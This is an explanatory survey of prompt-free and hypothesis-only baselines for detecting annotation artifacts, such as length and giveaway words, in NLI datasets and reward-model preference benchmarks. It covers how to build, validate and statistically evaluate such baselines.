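# Response-only and prompt-free baselines for finding artifacts in preference test pairs

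## What is a prompt-free baseline, and where does the idea come from?

A prompt-free baseline is a model that tries to pick the better of two responses without reading the prompt they answer. Researchers use one to check their test data. If the baseline picks correctly more often than chance, the responses alone partly predict the labels, and a high score on the test may come partly from features of the responses rather than from judging how well they answer the prompt.

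In an invented test pair, one response is "Canberra is the capital of Australia. Parliament has met there since 1927." and the other is "Sydney, I think." Most readers would pick the first without seeing the question, perhaps because it is longer, sounds more confident, or reads like a finished answer. They would be right if the question was "What is the capital of Australia?" but wrong if it was which city hosted the 2000 Olympics, even though the responses are the same. On a test with only questions about capitals, someone who guesses this way could score as well as someone who judges the responses against the question.

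Researchers use preference pairs to test reward models. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers train it to match the preferences of people or other models, then use its scores to train a language model. Each preference pair has a prompt and two responses, one labeled "chosen" (better) and the other "rejected" (worse). Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the chosen response the higher score. Random guessing gets 50% on average.

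Scores on such benchmarks matter because they influence which reward models people use in training. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a new way to train reward models, relies mainly on RewardBench 2 for its tests on unfamiliar data, on the grounds that scores there correlate strongly with downstream performance.

An artifact is a pattern, left by the way the data was made, that lets a model predict the label without the skill the test is meant to measure. For example, if people wrote the rejected responses in a hurry and kept them short, a reward model can do well on the test by scoring short responses lower. To look for artifacts, researchers use partial-input baselines, which withhold part of the input from a model to see whether it can still do the task. Prompt-free baselines do this for preference pairs by withholding the prompt. A response-only classifier trains on the full text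 of the responses, while a surface-feature baseline gets only measurable features such as length, formatting or the presence of refusal phrases. The simplest surface-feature baseline is the length rule, which always picks the longer response.

### Sentences written to order

The method took its present shape in 2018, in research on natural language inference. In this task, a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must label how they relate. The label is entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if definitely false, and neutral if it might be true. Since the label describes a relation between the two sentences, nobody should be able to work it out from only one of them.

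The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, made the task popular. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) describe it in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. To make it large enough to train neural networks on, they paid about 2,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to write sentences. Workers saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. In the example from the instructions, the caption was "Two dogs are running through a field", and a worker could write "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possibly true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false). The original caption became the premise and the new ones became hypotheses. The corpus contains 570,152 labelled pairs, with the three labels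 in almost equal numbers because every worker had to supply one of each.

Bowman and colleagues checked the labels on about a tenth of the pairs by asking four more workers to judge the relation between the sentences. At least three of the five votes agreed for 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed for 58%. This shows that the labels are right for someone who reads both sentences, but not whether someone who reads only the hypothesis could guess them.

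There was reason to suspect that someone could, because a worker who has to quickly write a false caption for one photo after another will find a trick that works and keep using it.

### What the hypothesis gives away

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* by training fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as a bag of words and word pairs, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. They repeated the test on MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI whose premises come from more varied sources, such as fiction, letters and telephone speech. FastText's accuracy was 53.9% on test items from the same genres as the training data and 52.3% on items from other genres, compared with 35.4% and 35.2%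 for the most common label.

Even by 2018 standards, fastText was a simple tool, which makes the result a more serious problem for the datasets. Any model with more capacity could presumably find the same signal, and perhaps more of it.

The giveaways were easy to read off. Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by how strongly each one goes with a label:

- Entailed hypotheses lean on generic words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", and on vague quantities such as "at least".
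- Neutral hypotheses add details that the premise neither supports nor rules out, through modifiers ("tall", "sad"), superlatives ("favorite") and reasons ("because").
- Contradictions use negation ("nobody", "no", "never") or an activity that excludes whatever the photo shows. "Sleeping" contradicts nearly everything. "Cat" is also a strong sign, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

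Part of this comes from the instructions. The example that every SNLI worker saw has both "animals" and "outdoors" in its true caption and a purpose clause, "to catch a stick", in its possibly true one. Length also helps predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis has nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer, and half of all hypotheses with twelve or more are neutral. Workers seem to have made many true captions by deleting words from the original. 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, against 0.2% of the others. Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so no single word explains the 67%, and the classifier must be combining many small patterns in how workers wrote.

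In the same paper, Gururangan and colleagues introduced a way of splitting test sets with the baseline that later work has copied widely. They labelled items "easy" if the hypothesis-only classifier got them right and "hard" if it didn't, then scored ordinary inference models, which also see the premise, on each part. The best of the three they tried, DIIN, scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The corresponding MultiNLI scores were 77.0%, 87.6% and 64.1%. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts and that the field had overestimated them.

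That conclusion goes a little beyond the numbers, because an item can be easy for two reasons at once. The label of "Nobody is outside" can be guessed without the premise, and the sentence also clearly contradicts the premise. Some gap between easy and hard items would therefore appear even in a model that used no shortcuts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, split MultiNLI the same way and tested OLMo 3 32B, an open language model, with no extra training on the task. Their results give a rough idea of the size of that gap. The model scored 93.6% on the easy items and 87.4% on the hard ones, a difference of about six points, compared with more than twenty for DIIN. The two models differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that most of the gap in 2018 came from shortcuts the models of that time learned from their training hypotheses. Srikanth and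 Rudinger (2022) disputed the separate claim that models trained on such data ignore the premise.

Stronger models narrowed the gap between easy and hard items but did not close it. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) first replicated the fastText result on SNLI (67.2%) and then built a stricter hard set. They collected phrases that occur mostly with one label in the training data (for example, 85.2% of hypotheses containing "video games" are contradictions) and kept as hard only the items where every such phrase is associated with a wrong label. RoBERTa, among the best models of its day, scored 98.9% on their easy SNLI items and 75.8% on the hard ones.

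Gururangan and colleagues warned against simply deleting the easy items. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it would become a clue to those labels instead. They also pointed out that each item is correctly labeled and that the problem is the distribution of the items.

### Ten datasets

SNLI and MultiNLI were built in the same way, so the next step was to test datasets built differently. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues did this the same year in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). They modified InferSent, a neural network that did well on SNLI at the time, to receive only the hypothesis, and trained it on ten datasets of three kinds. In the "elicited" datasets, people wrote the hypotheses. In the "judged" datasets, an automatic procedure mostly supplied the sentence pairs and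 people only labelled them. The "recast" datasets were converted automatically from data for other language tasks.

| Dataset | Kind | Hypothesis-only accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | elicited | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI (development set) | elicited | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SciTail | judged | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | judged | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| ADD-1 | judged | 85.3 | 85.3 |
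| SICK | judged | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | judged | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| SPR | recast | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | recast | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| DPR | recast | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The hypothesis-only model beat the most common label on six of the ten datasets. On SPR it also beat the best published result (80.6%), even counting systems that used the premise. The largest gains relative to the most common label were on the two datasets where people wrote the hypotheses to order. Accuracy doubled on SNLI and rose by more than half on MultiNLI, compared with about a third on SPR. That fits the explanation based on workers' habits, although Poliak and colleagues saw no general rule linking the way a dataset was made to the size of the leak. On the other four datasets the model predicted the most common label every time. As Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber argued a year later, that does not prove those four are free of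 artifacts.

This paper is especially useful for preference data because it shows that the baseline succeeded for different reasons on different datasets. On SNLI the model relied on the familiar giveaway words, while on FN+ it relied on grammar. FN+'s makers had swapped words automatically, and bad swaps produced both a "not entailed" label and an ungrammatical sentence, such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues read 200 of the sentences by hand. Among hypotheses the model had labeled correctly, 88% of the 50 entailed ones were grammatical, compared with only 20% of the 50 not-entailed ones.

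SPR hypotheses state properties of things in a sentence, for example that someone was sentient. The model got "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient" right without the premise, as any person would, since experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues distinguished this from relying on giveaway words. They wrote that a model that uses regularities of the real world is "not strictly wrong", but that anyone using the data should know that these items do not need the premise.

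### When machines write the hypotheses

Much preference data now comes from language models rather than paid workers, but the problem does not seem limited to human writers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave the SNLI instructions, almost word for word, to three models from 2023: GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b. Each model wrote 133,629 training hypotheses for the same captions. They then trained two hypothesis-only classifiers on each set: Naive Bayes, which combines the evidence of single words, and BERT, a pretrained neural network.

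| Who wrote the hypotheses | Naive Bayes accuracy (%) | BERT accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 64 | 72 |
| Mistral 7b | 80 | 86 |
| Llama-2 70b | 85 | 91 |
| GPT-4 | 92 | 96 |

The machine-written hypotheses were much easier to classify from the hypothesis alone than the human ones, because each model repeated its own patterns more consistently than a crowd of 2,500 people could. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of the roughly 44,500 contradictions in its training set, or more than one in five. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), a longer version of the study, showed that a Naive Bayes model restricted to the ten most informative words still exceeded 60% accuracy on every machine-written set, but on the human-written SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

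The habits also overlapped with human ones. The BERT classifier trained on SNLI's human hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses. The shared example in the instructions may partly explain this, since it contains several of the giveaway words (such as "There" for entailment).

Accurate labels don't prevent these artifacts. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each set by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, against 92.7% for SNLI. The GPT-4 set therefore had the most accurate labels, but they were also the easiest for a blind classifier to predict. The classifier's exact accuracy figures shouldn't be carried over to preference data, because they come from raw output that models now several generations old produced with a single set of instructions. Careful filtering would presumably have lowered them.

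The instructions do make a difference, and current models still benefit from the cues when they are present. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had two recent models write new hypotheses in two styles, one following MultiNLI's instructions and examples, the other following instructions to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. They based the items on Wikipedia text from September 2026 onwards, so that none of the tested models could have seen them before, and kept 368 that human volunteers had confirmed. Then they deleted all the nouns and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each of eight language models kept. The models kept 50 to 75% on the MultiNLI-style items and 37 to 57% on the cue-free items, and all eight did better with the cues than without.

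Yet with the text intact, the same models scored between 93% and 98% on the cue-free items. They could draw the inference, but their scores on a benchmark full of cues could not show that. The sizes of these differences are rough, because the new set is small, most items were checked by only one volunteer, and the cue-free hypotheses are also longer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's hypothesis-only classifier gets 54.3% on MultiNLI, about what fastText got in 2018. It gets 42 to 43% on ANLI, whose makers asked annotators to write hypotheses that fooled strong models.

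### From one hypothesis to two responses

Other fields took up the method. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) traces its use in fact verification, where Schuster and colleagues found in 2019 that models given only a claim remained competitive with models given both the claim and its evidence. Some makers of preference benchmarks now run the check on their own data. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), for example, tests whether style alone separates its chosen responses from its rejected ones.

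Moving the idea to preference pairs changes three things. First, the baseline compares two texts instead of classifying one. A precedent for this comes from the story cloze task, in which a system reads the first four sentences of a story and picks the right ending from two. It is slightly older than the 2018 papers, and Poliak and colleagues cite it as an inspiration. The same person wrote both endings, so differences between writers could not give the answer away, and the task's creators had tried nine simple baselines and found them all near chance.

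In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) trained a logistic regression on story endings without the stories, using only each ending's length, short runs of words and short runs of characters. It classified single endings as right or wrong with 64.5% accuracy. Given both endings, it picked the right one 72.4% of the time, within 2.3 points of the best system then available. People write differently when they are trying to be incoherent, and the wrong endings had fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates".

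Most of the jump from 64.5% to 72.4% follows mathematically from scoring pairs instead of single endings. If the classifier's scores for right and wrong endings follow two bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of 64.5% on single endings puts the curves about 0.74 standard deviations apart. At that distance, a random right ending outscores a random wrong one about 70% of the time. The remaining couple of points may come from the two endings sharing an author, whose habits appear in both and cancel out. A weak cue on single texts can therefore look considerably stronger on pairs, so the two kinds of percentage are not comparable.

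The second change is that the label becomes relative. In SNLI "contradiction" belongs to a hypothesis and its premise, and a word like "nobody" can point to it directly. A response is only ever better or worse than the other response in its pair, and the one that wins here might lose elsewhere. Reward models have this built into their training. The usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that people prefer response y⁺ to response y⁻ for a prompt x at

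P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores counts. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, one can add any amount that depends on the prompt alone to both scores and the probability stays the same. It follows that a model with the prompt and neither response can do no better than chance. Whatever a partial-input baseline finds, it has to find in a difference between the responses. A response of 300 words gives nothing away by itself, but it may do so next to one of 100.

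Those differences depend on where the two responses came from. The rejected one may come from the same model as the chosen one, an earlier version of that model, a model set up to write bad answers, or a person. Each of these sources can create artifacts, as the instructions to crowd workers did in SNLI. RewardBench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, mixes several of these sources.

The third change is the most troublesome because the quality of a response is partly visible without its prompt. For example, in *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) examined TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, in the version that pairs one true answer with one false one. They gave a logistic regression six surface features of each answer, covering negation, hedging, length and vocabulary, but not the question. It told true answers from false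 ones 68.9% of the time. The count of negation words contributed the most, and accuracy fell to 62.5% without it.

Namjoo and colleagues think a test of truthfulness should not leak this much information, and they are probably right. But they also concede that when a question rests on a myth, an answer that denies something is often correct. The artifact is clearer in HaluEval QA, a benchmark of invented answers, where their six features separate right from wrong answers almost perfectly. Wrong answers there average 11.2 words and right ones 2.3, a difference that has nothing to do with truth.

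This ambiguity is pervasive in preference pairs. In natural language inference, cases like the sentient experts were a side issue, because the label described the relation between premise and hypothesis, and a hypothesis had little merit of its own. A response can be good or bad on its own. One that breaks off halfway, or claims that water boils at 50 °C at sea level, is worse than a sound one under nearly any prompt, so a baseline that scores it lower is picking up a flaw that people care about.

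## How is a prompt-free baseline built and run on preference pairs?

Most prompt-free baselines compute a score s(y) from the response y alone and pick the response with the higher score. The weakest use a word count, and the strongest use a language model that has read the whole response. A strong baseline's success shows only that the responses contain some usable cue, so it makes sense to also run several weaker ones, where it is clear which cue each used.

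### Four ways to score a response

The length rule sets s(y) to the length of y and needs no training. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used it to check whether three preference datasets favoured longer responses, and it beat chance on all of them. Length can be measured in words, characters or tokens (the word pieces that language models read), and these give quite different answers for code or Chinese text. Ties should count as half right, because a coin flip would be right half the time.

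The next step up is a logistic regression on several measurable features. Let f(y) be a list of numbers describing a response, such as its length in hundreds of words, its number of bullet points and whether it contains an apology. The regression learns a weight for each feature, collected in w, and predicts

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(w · (f(y₁) − f(y₂))),

with the same σ as in the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose length is the only feature and its weight comes out at 0.5. A response 100 words longer than its rival then wins with probability σ(0.5), or 62%, and one 300 words longer wins with probability σ(1.5), or 82%.

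This regression should omit the intercept, the constant that ordinary regressions add before applying σ. The intercept would represent an advantage of being listed first. If a data file lists the chosen response first in every pair, a regression with an intercept can score 100% by always picking the first response. Without an intercept, swapping the two responses only flips the sign of the difference. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), each response keeps the same predicted chance of winning in either order.

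A bag-of-words model uses the same equation, but f(y) holds the count of every word in the vocabulary. It ignores word order, but it can pick up habitual wording, such as "certainly" or "I'm sorry", that nobody thought to put on the feature list. Its largest weights show which words most strongly separate chosen from rejected responses. There are often more words than pairs, so the regression needs a penalty on large weights to avoid memorising the training data.

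Length can dominate all of these models, and balancing the pairs by length first is one way to see what else they pick up. Singhal and colleagues sorted pairs by length difference into bins ten tokens wide, then randomly dropped pairs until the longer response won half the time in every bin. The length rule scores about 50% on such data by construction, so any signal the bag-of-words model still finds is mostly something other than length.

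The strongest of the four baselines is a language model fine-tuned in the way developers train reward models, but without the prompt. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the training of a family of open language models, gives the usual Bradley–Terry objective: make the average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) as large as possible. Putting s(y) in place of r(x, y) gives the response-only version, which minimises the loss

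L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log σ(s(yᵢ⁺) − s(yᵢ⁻))

over N training pairs. As *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, training on this kind of loss is logistic regression on differences between scores. It is therefore the same equation as before, with a neural network supplying s(y) instead of w · f(y), and any difference in accuracy between the baselines comes from what their scores can represent and how well the training data pins them down.

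A model that reads both responses together can use information that s(y) cannot, because s(y) scores each response separately. In the invented example about Canberra and Sydney, two answers that each name an Australian city strongly hint at the question, though either alone is only a weak hint. The order of the responses can affect the joint model's predictions, so it needs pairs in random order, and averaging its predictions over both orders is a sensible precaution.

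In a conversation with several turns, removing the prompt means removing everything before the final response, including any system message and the assistant's earlier replies, since those answer the user's earlier messages and reveal the subject. The final response can still reveal part of the prompt. For example, one that opens with "Here is a poem about autumn" restates most of the request. Cutting such sentences would change the responses under test, so it is better to leave them in and accept that the baseline sometimes has information about the prompt. The model should also train without prompts from the start. Blanking the prompt of an already trained reward model is a different experiment, covered in its own section below.

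### Where the training pairs come from

A trained baseline needs labelled pairs, and its score means different things depending on their source.

The training pairs can come from the benchmark itself, through cross-validation. The tester splits the benchmark into, say, five parts, trains on four, scores the fifth, and repeats this until every pair has a prediction from a model that never trained on it. The result measures how separable the benchmark's chosen and rejected responses are.

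*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for this design, using benchmarks that ask questions about images and video. The researchers withheld these and fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, an open language model, on the text of the questions and answer options. On the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, which tests spatial reasoning about videos, the model's average score rose from 25.5 before training to 39.1 after. On MMStar, whose makers had already filtered out questions that language models could answer without the images, it rose only from 24.2 to 29.5. Testing the model only before fine-tuning would have made the two benchmarks look equally sound.

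The score before training is also useful for preference pairs. A language model that picks the better response without the prompt or any fine-tuning relies on what it already knows about facts and good writing. Any gain from training on the benchmark more closely reflects the benchmark's own regularities. Brown and colleagues found a clear example of this difference in MMMU, a set of knowledge-heavy questions from many subjects. Training on MMMU changed Qwen2-7B's score from 34.2 to 33.6, while GPT-4o, a larger model with no such training, answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image. Prior knowledge and benchmark regularities are harder to separate in preference data, because training also teaches the model which ordinary good qualities the labels reward.

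The training pairs can instead come from other preference data, so that the benchmark is used only for testing. This measures whether a bias in that data carries over to the benchmark. It also better matches how real reward models are trained, since their developers should not train on the benchmark. The bias can carry over strongly when the same process produced both sets. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 new questions, made by applying VSI-Bench's templates to other scenes. Its score on VSI-Bench rose 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 points without it.

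Each design can miss what the other finds, so the two scores are most useful together:

| Cross-validated on the benchmark | Trained on other data | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above chance | Near chance | The benchmark has cues of its own, which models trained on that other data have probably not learned |
| Above chance | Above chance | Both datasets share a bias, and reward models trained on the other data may profit from it |
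| Above chance | Below chance | The same cue points in opposite directions, so a model that learned it elsewhere loses points |
| Near chance | Above chance | The benchmark is too small for the baseline to learn from, but the bias is there |

How well a baseline transfers can depend on which dataset it was trained on, so it is worth trying more than one. In Proebsting and Poliak's study of machine-written hypotheses, the BERT classifier trained on human-written hypotheses also did well on GPT-4's, but the one trained on GPT-4's scored only 65% on the human-written ones.

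### Splitting by prompt and by generator

Cross-validation only works if the held-out pairs are new to the baseline, so all pairs that share a prompt should go into the same fold. Many preference datasets contain several pairs for one prompt, often with the same chosen response paired against several rejected ones. A random split then puts the same response in both the training and test sets, and the baseline can score well by remembering it. Even without exact repeats, the baseline may learn that responses to a certain question are good when they mention a certain name.

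Brown and colleagues measured how much scores change when related questions are kept in the same fold. On VSI-Bench, their second baseline, a random forest (a set of many decision trees) trained on hand-made features of the questions, scored 43.0 with random folds and 38.8 when all questions about a scene were in the same fold. The fine-tuned language model's gain on VSI-Bench fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points. On CV-Bench, another visual benchmark, grouping by image lowered the random forest's score only from 56.1 to 55.7. They recommend reporting results both with and without grouping.

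Splitting the pairs by generator tests for a different shortcut. If one model wrote most of the chosen responses and another wrote most of the rejected ones, a response-only classifier can succeed by recognising which model wrote each response. Training on pairs from some generators and testing on pairs from others removes this shortcut, and a large drop in accuracy means that the baseline had learned particular models' habits instead of general signs of quality. Proebsting and Poliak's classifier, trained on GPT-4's hypotheses, scored 96% on hypotheses from GPT-4 but 73% on Llama-2's and 68% on Mistral's. Always guessing one label gets about a third right, so much, but not all, of what the classifier learned was common to all three models.

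Holding out a generator is harder with preference pairs because each pair has two responses, and every training pair in which that generator produced either one must be dropped. This can quickly use up a small benchmark. The choice of language model for the baseline may also matter. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models score text from the model they were built on slightly higher than other reward models do, and that the difference is statistically significant. A response-only classifier could presumably have the same bias, so a result that holds with only one starting model is suspect.

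Features can also leak labels more subtly. Suppose the regression includes the share of comparisons that a response's generator wins. If the tester computes this share over the whole benchmark, the feature includes information from the held-out labels. Brown and colleagues suggest checking for this by shuffling the held-out fold's labels and recomputing its features. If any feature changes, it is leaking labels.

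### Fixing the direction of a rule

A rule that always picks the longer response and scores 35% is as informative as one that scores 65%, since always picking the shorter response would score 65%. A feature unrelated to the labels will land a little above or below 50% by chance, so a tester who always reports the better direction will report an average of 55.6% on 50 pairs and 52.0% on 400. The direction therefore has to be chosen using the training folds, another dataset, or a guess made before looking at the results.

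Learning the direction of a length rule from the training folds can push its cross-validated score below 50% even when length predicts nothing. Suppose the longer response wins in exactly half of a benchmark's pairs. If it wins more than half the time in one fold, it must win less than half the time in the remaining folds. The rule learned from those folds therefore prefers the shorter response, which is wrong for most pairs in the held-out fold. A cross-validated score slightly under chance is therefore not evidence of a reversed cue.

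### How certain is 62%?

Suppose a baseline picks the chosen response in 248 of 400 pairs, which is 62.0%. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.62 × 0.38/400) = 0.0243, or 2.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 57.2% to 66.8%. Random guessing would get 248 or more pairs right about once in a million attempts, so the baseline's result is almost certainly not due to chance.

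That calculation treats every pair as a separate draw. If the 400 pairs come from 100 prompts with four pairs each, and the baseline tends to get all four right or all four wrong, there are only about 100 independent results, and the interval widens to 52.5% to 71.5%. The usual remedy is to resample whole prompts with replacement many times, recompute the accuracy each time, and take the range that covers 95% of the results. The interval also leaves out random variation from training. When Brown and colleagues reran their procedure on CV-Bench, the gain from fine-tuning varied between about 13 and 18 points depending on the run and the folds.

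Testing many small subsets can produce false alarms. Benchmarks often report accuracy by category, and a category may have only 50 pairs. On 50 pairs, a baseline with no signal gets 33 or more right, or 17 or fewer, about 3.3% of the time. Those cutoffs come closest to the customary 5% limit without exceeding it. Across 20 such categories, the chance of at least one false alarm is 49% if the categories are independent. Testing ten features on each category makes 200 tests, with six or seven false alarms expected. A search like this is likely to find a category where, say, the response with more commas wins two times in three, even if commas have no bearing on which response is preferred.

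The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. With 20 categories of 50 pairs each, a category is then flagged only if the baseline gets 37 or more pairs right, or 13 or fewer. This makes real cues very hard to detect. A baseline whose true accuracy is 60% reaches the uncorrected cutoff of 33 in only 24% of samples of 50 pairs, and the corrected cutoff of 37 in about 3%. Tests on categories this small can neither confirm a moderate cue nor rule one out. It is better to choose one test over the whole benchmark in advance, treat anything odd in a category as a lead, and check it on new pairs made in the same way.

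### What to compare the score with

*RMGAP* (2026), which tests how well reward models adapt to differing preferences, has four responses to each prompt, one of which is the target. Chance accuracy is 25% in this format and 50% on pairs, so the scores are hard to compare by eye. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for the story endings, a cue that gets 62% on pairs would pick the right response out of four about 37% of the time.

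The highest achievable accuracy is less obvious, because people disagree about which response is better and no model can predict their disagreements. The standard reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of long answers to questions, reached only 61.5% even though it saw the prompt. A prompt-free baseline that got 58% on such data would nearly match that model, while the same score on a benchmark where reward models reach 95% would indicate only a minor artifact.

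The most informative comparison for a prompt-free baseline is with a full-input model of the same size. Both should start from the same language model and use the same training pairs, folds and amount of tuning, so that the prompt is the only difference. The gap between a bag-of-words baseline and a large reward model would combine the effect of seeing the prompt with the effect of using a more capable model.

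Both models should also be tested on the same pairs, because the comparison is then more precise than two separate intervals suggest. Suppose the full-input model gets 312 of the 400 pairs right (78%) and the baseline gets 248, with 100 pairs that only the full-input model gets right and 36 that only the baseline does. The difference is 64 pairs, or 16 points, and its standard error is √(100 + 36 − 64²/400)/400, or 2.8 points. The 95% interval for the gain from the prompt is therefore 10.5 to 21.5 points.

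### How much information the prompt adds

Accuracy records which response a model favoured but not how confident it was. A measure in bits captures both. It also gives an exact meaning to "what the prompt adds", using a definition from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020).

Their starting point is an encrypted message. In Claude Shannon's classical theory, the message carries as much information as its plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For a reader who can't, it is useless. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a family of models, V. Write H_V(Y | X) for the lowest average loss, −log₂ of the probability given to the correct label Y, that any model in V can reach when it sees the input X. Write H_V(Y) for the same quantity when the model sees no input. The usable information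 in X is then

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Xu and colleagues require that, for any prediction a model in the family can make, the family also includes a model that makes that prediction for every input. The true value is therefore never negative, since a model can always ignore an input that doesn't help.

Estimating it requires fine-tuning one model with the input and one without, then measuring each model's average loss on held-out data. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) did this for SNLI with BERT in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*. Averaged over the three labels, the premise and hypothesis together contained about 1.19 bits about the label, the hypothesis alone 0.57 bits, and the premise alone almost nothing. By this measure too, close to half of the information BERT could use was in the hypothesis.

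For preference pairs in random order, the label is which of the two responses is the chosen one, and H_V(label) is 1 bit. The information that the prompt adds to the responses is

I_V(prompt → label | responses) = H_V(label | responses) − H_V(label | prompt, responses).

The two terms are the average held-out losses of the response-only classifier and the full-input model. (Most software uses natural logarithms, so its losses have to be divided by 0.693 to get bits.) For simplicity, suppose each model from the last example is equally confident on every pair and is right as often as its confidence predicts. The baseline, at 62% accuracy, then has a loss of 0.958 bits, and the full-input model, at 78%, has a loss of 0.760. The responses alone contribute 0.042 bits and the prompt adds 0.198. The baseline therefore achieves 43% of the full-input model's accuracy gain over chance (12 of 28 points),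 but only 17% of the information. Both percentages are correct, but accuracy makes weak, uncertain guessing look better than it is.

The formula above compares two models that both see the responses, only one of which also sees the prompt. That model gains nothing from a prompt that merely repeats what the responses already reveal. *Conditional probing* (2021), a paper on measuring what the internal layers of language models encode, explains why this works better than subtracting a response-only model's score from a prompt-only model's score. On preference pairs, the prompt alone does no better than chance, so that subtraction would give the prompt a negative value whenever the response-only model beats chance.

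Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, applied the conditional formula to real preference datasets, conditioning on length instead of the responses. One dataset was SHP, which pairs Reddit comments and labels as preferred the one that got more upvotes without having been posted earlier. T5-base, a small language model, could use 0.117 bits from the full input, 0.066 bits from the difference in length alone, and 0.069 bits from the text beyond its length. The last two figures should add up to the information in text and length together, but their sum, 0.135 bits, is more than the 0.117 bits from the full input. Stating the length outright may have made it easier for T5-base to use, or the estimates may be off by 0.02 bits or so. If the estimates are off by that much, Zhang and colleagues' rule of counting anything under 0.01 bits as no information looks optimistic.

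Overtraining can also distort these estimates. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained too long on SNLI, the estimated information fell to its lowest point while accuracy had barely declined, because the models became less sure of the right labels well before they began to choose wrong ones. If the full-input model overfits and the response-only model doesn't, the prompt can seem to add no information, or even a negative amount. The estimates also apply only to the model family used. A model too weak to follow a mathematics problem will get no usable information from the problem's text, even when that text determines which solution is right.

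The same two models also give each pair a score, which is log₂ of the probability that the full-input model gives the chosen response, minus log₂ of the probability that the response-only classifier gives it. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.90, the prompt added 0.08 bits, and if they are 0.90 and 0.30, it added 1.58 bits. Sorting a benchmark by this score puts the pairs that need the prompt at one end and those that don't at the other, which makes it easy to read some of each. Averaging the scores within each category is useful for comparing categories, but Ethayarajh and colleagues caution that a category's average is not its usable information, because the models were trained on the whole dataset.

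## How often does length or another surface feature pick the preferred response?

On most of the preference datasets that researchers have checked, chosen responses tend to be longer, usually by a modest margin. Picking the longer response matches the preference label 56% to 63% of the time on the three datasets where Singhal and colleagues measured it. When only one of the two responses has lists or technical jargon, that response also tends to be preferred. When people chose between two samples from the same model, twelve text features combined predicted their choice only 54.8% of the time.

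### The length rule on three datasets

The three datasets got their labels in different ways. In WebGPT, human annotators compared about 19,600 pairs of model-written answers. "Stack" has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and the chosen answer is the one with more upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of automatically generated chatbot replies. Its makers added an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" to the prompt for one reply in each pair and labeled that reply as rejected, without anyone judging the replies.

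Picking the longer response was right on 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Llama model. These reward models, which saw the prompt, were right on 61.5%, 70% and 80% of pairs. The length rule therefore achieved 44% to 50% of the reward models' gain over chance. Measured in bits, it achieved 18% to 24%, assuming each predictor is equally confident on every pair.

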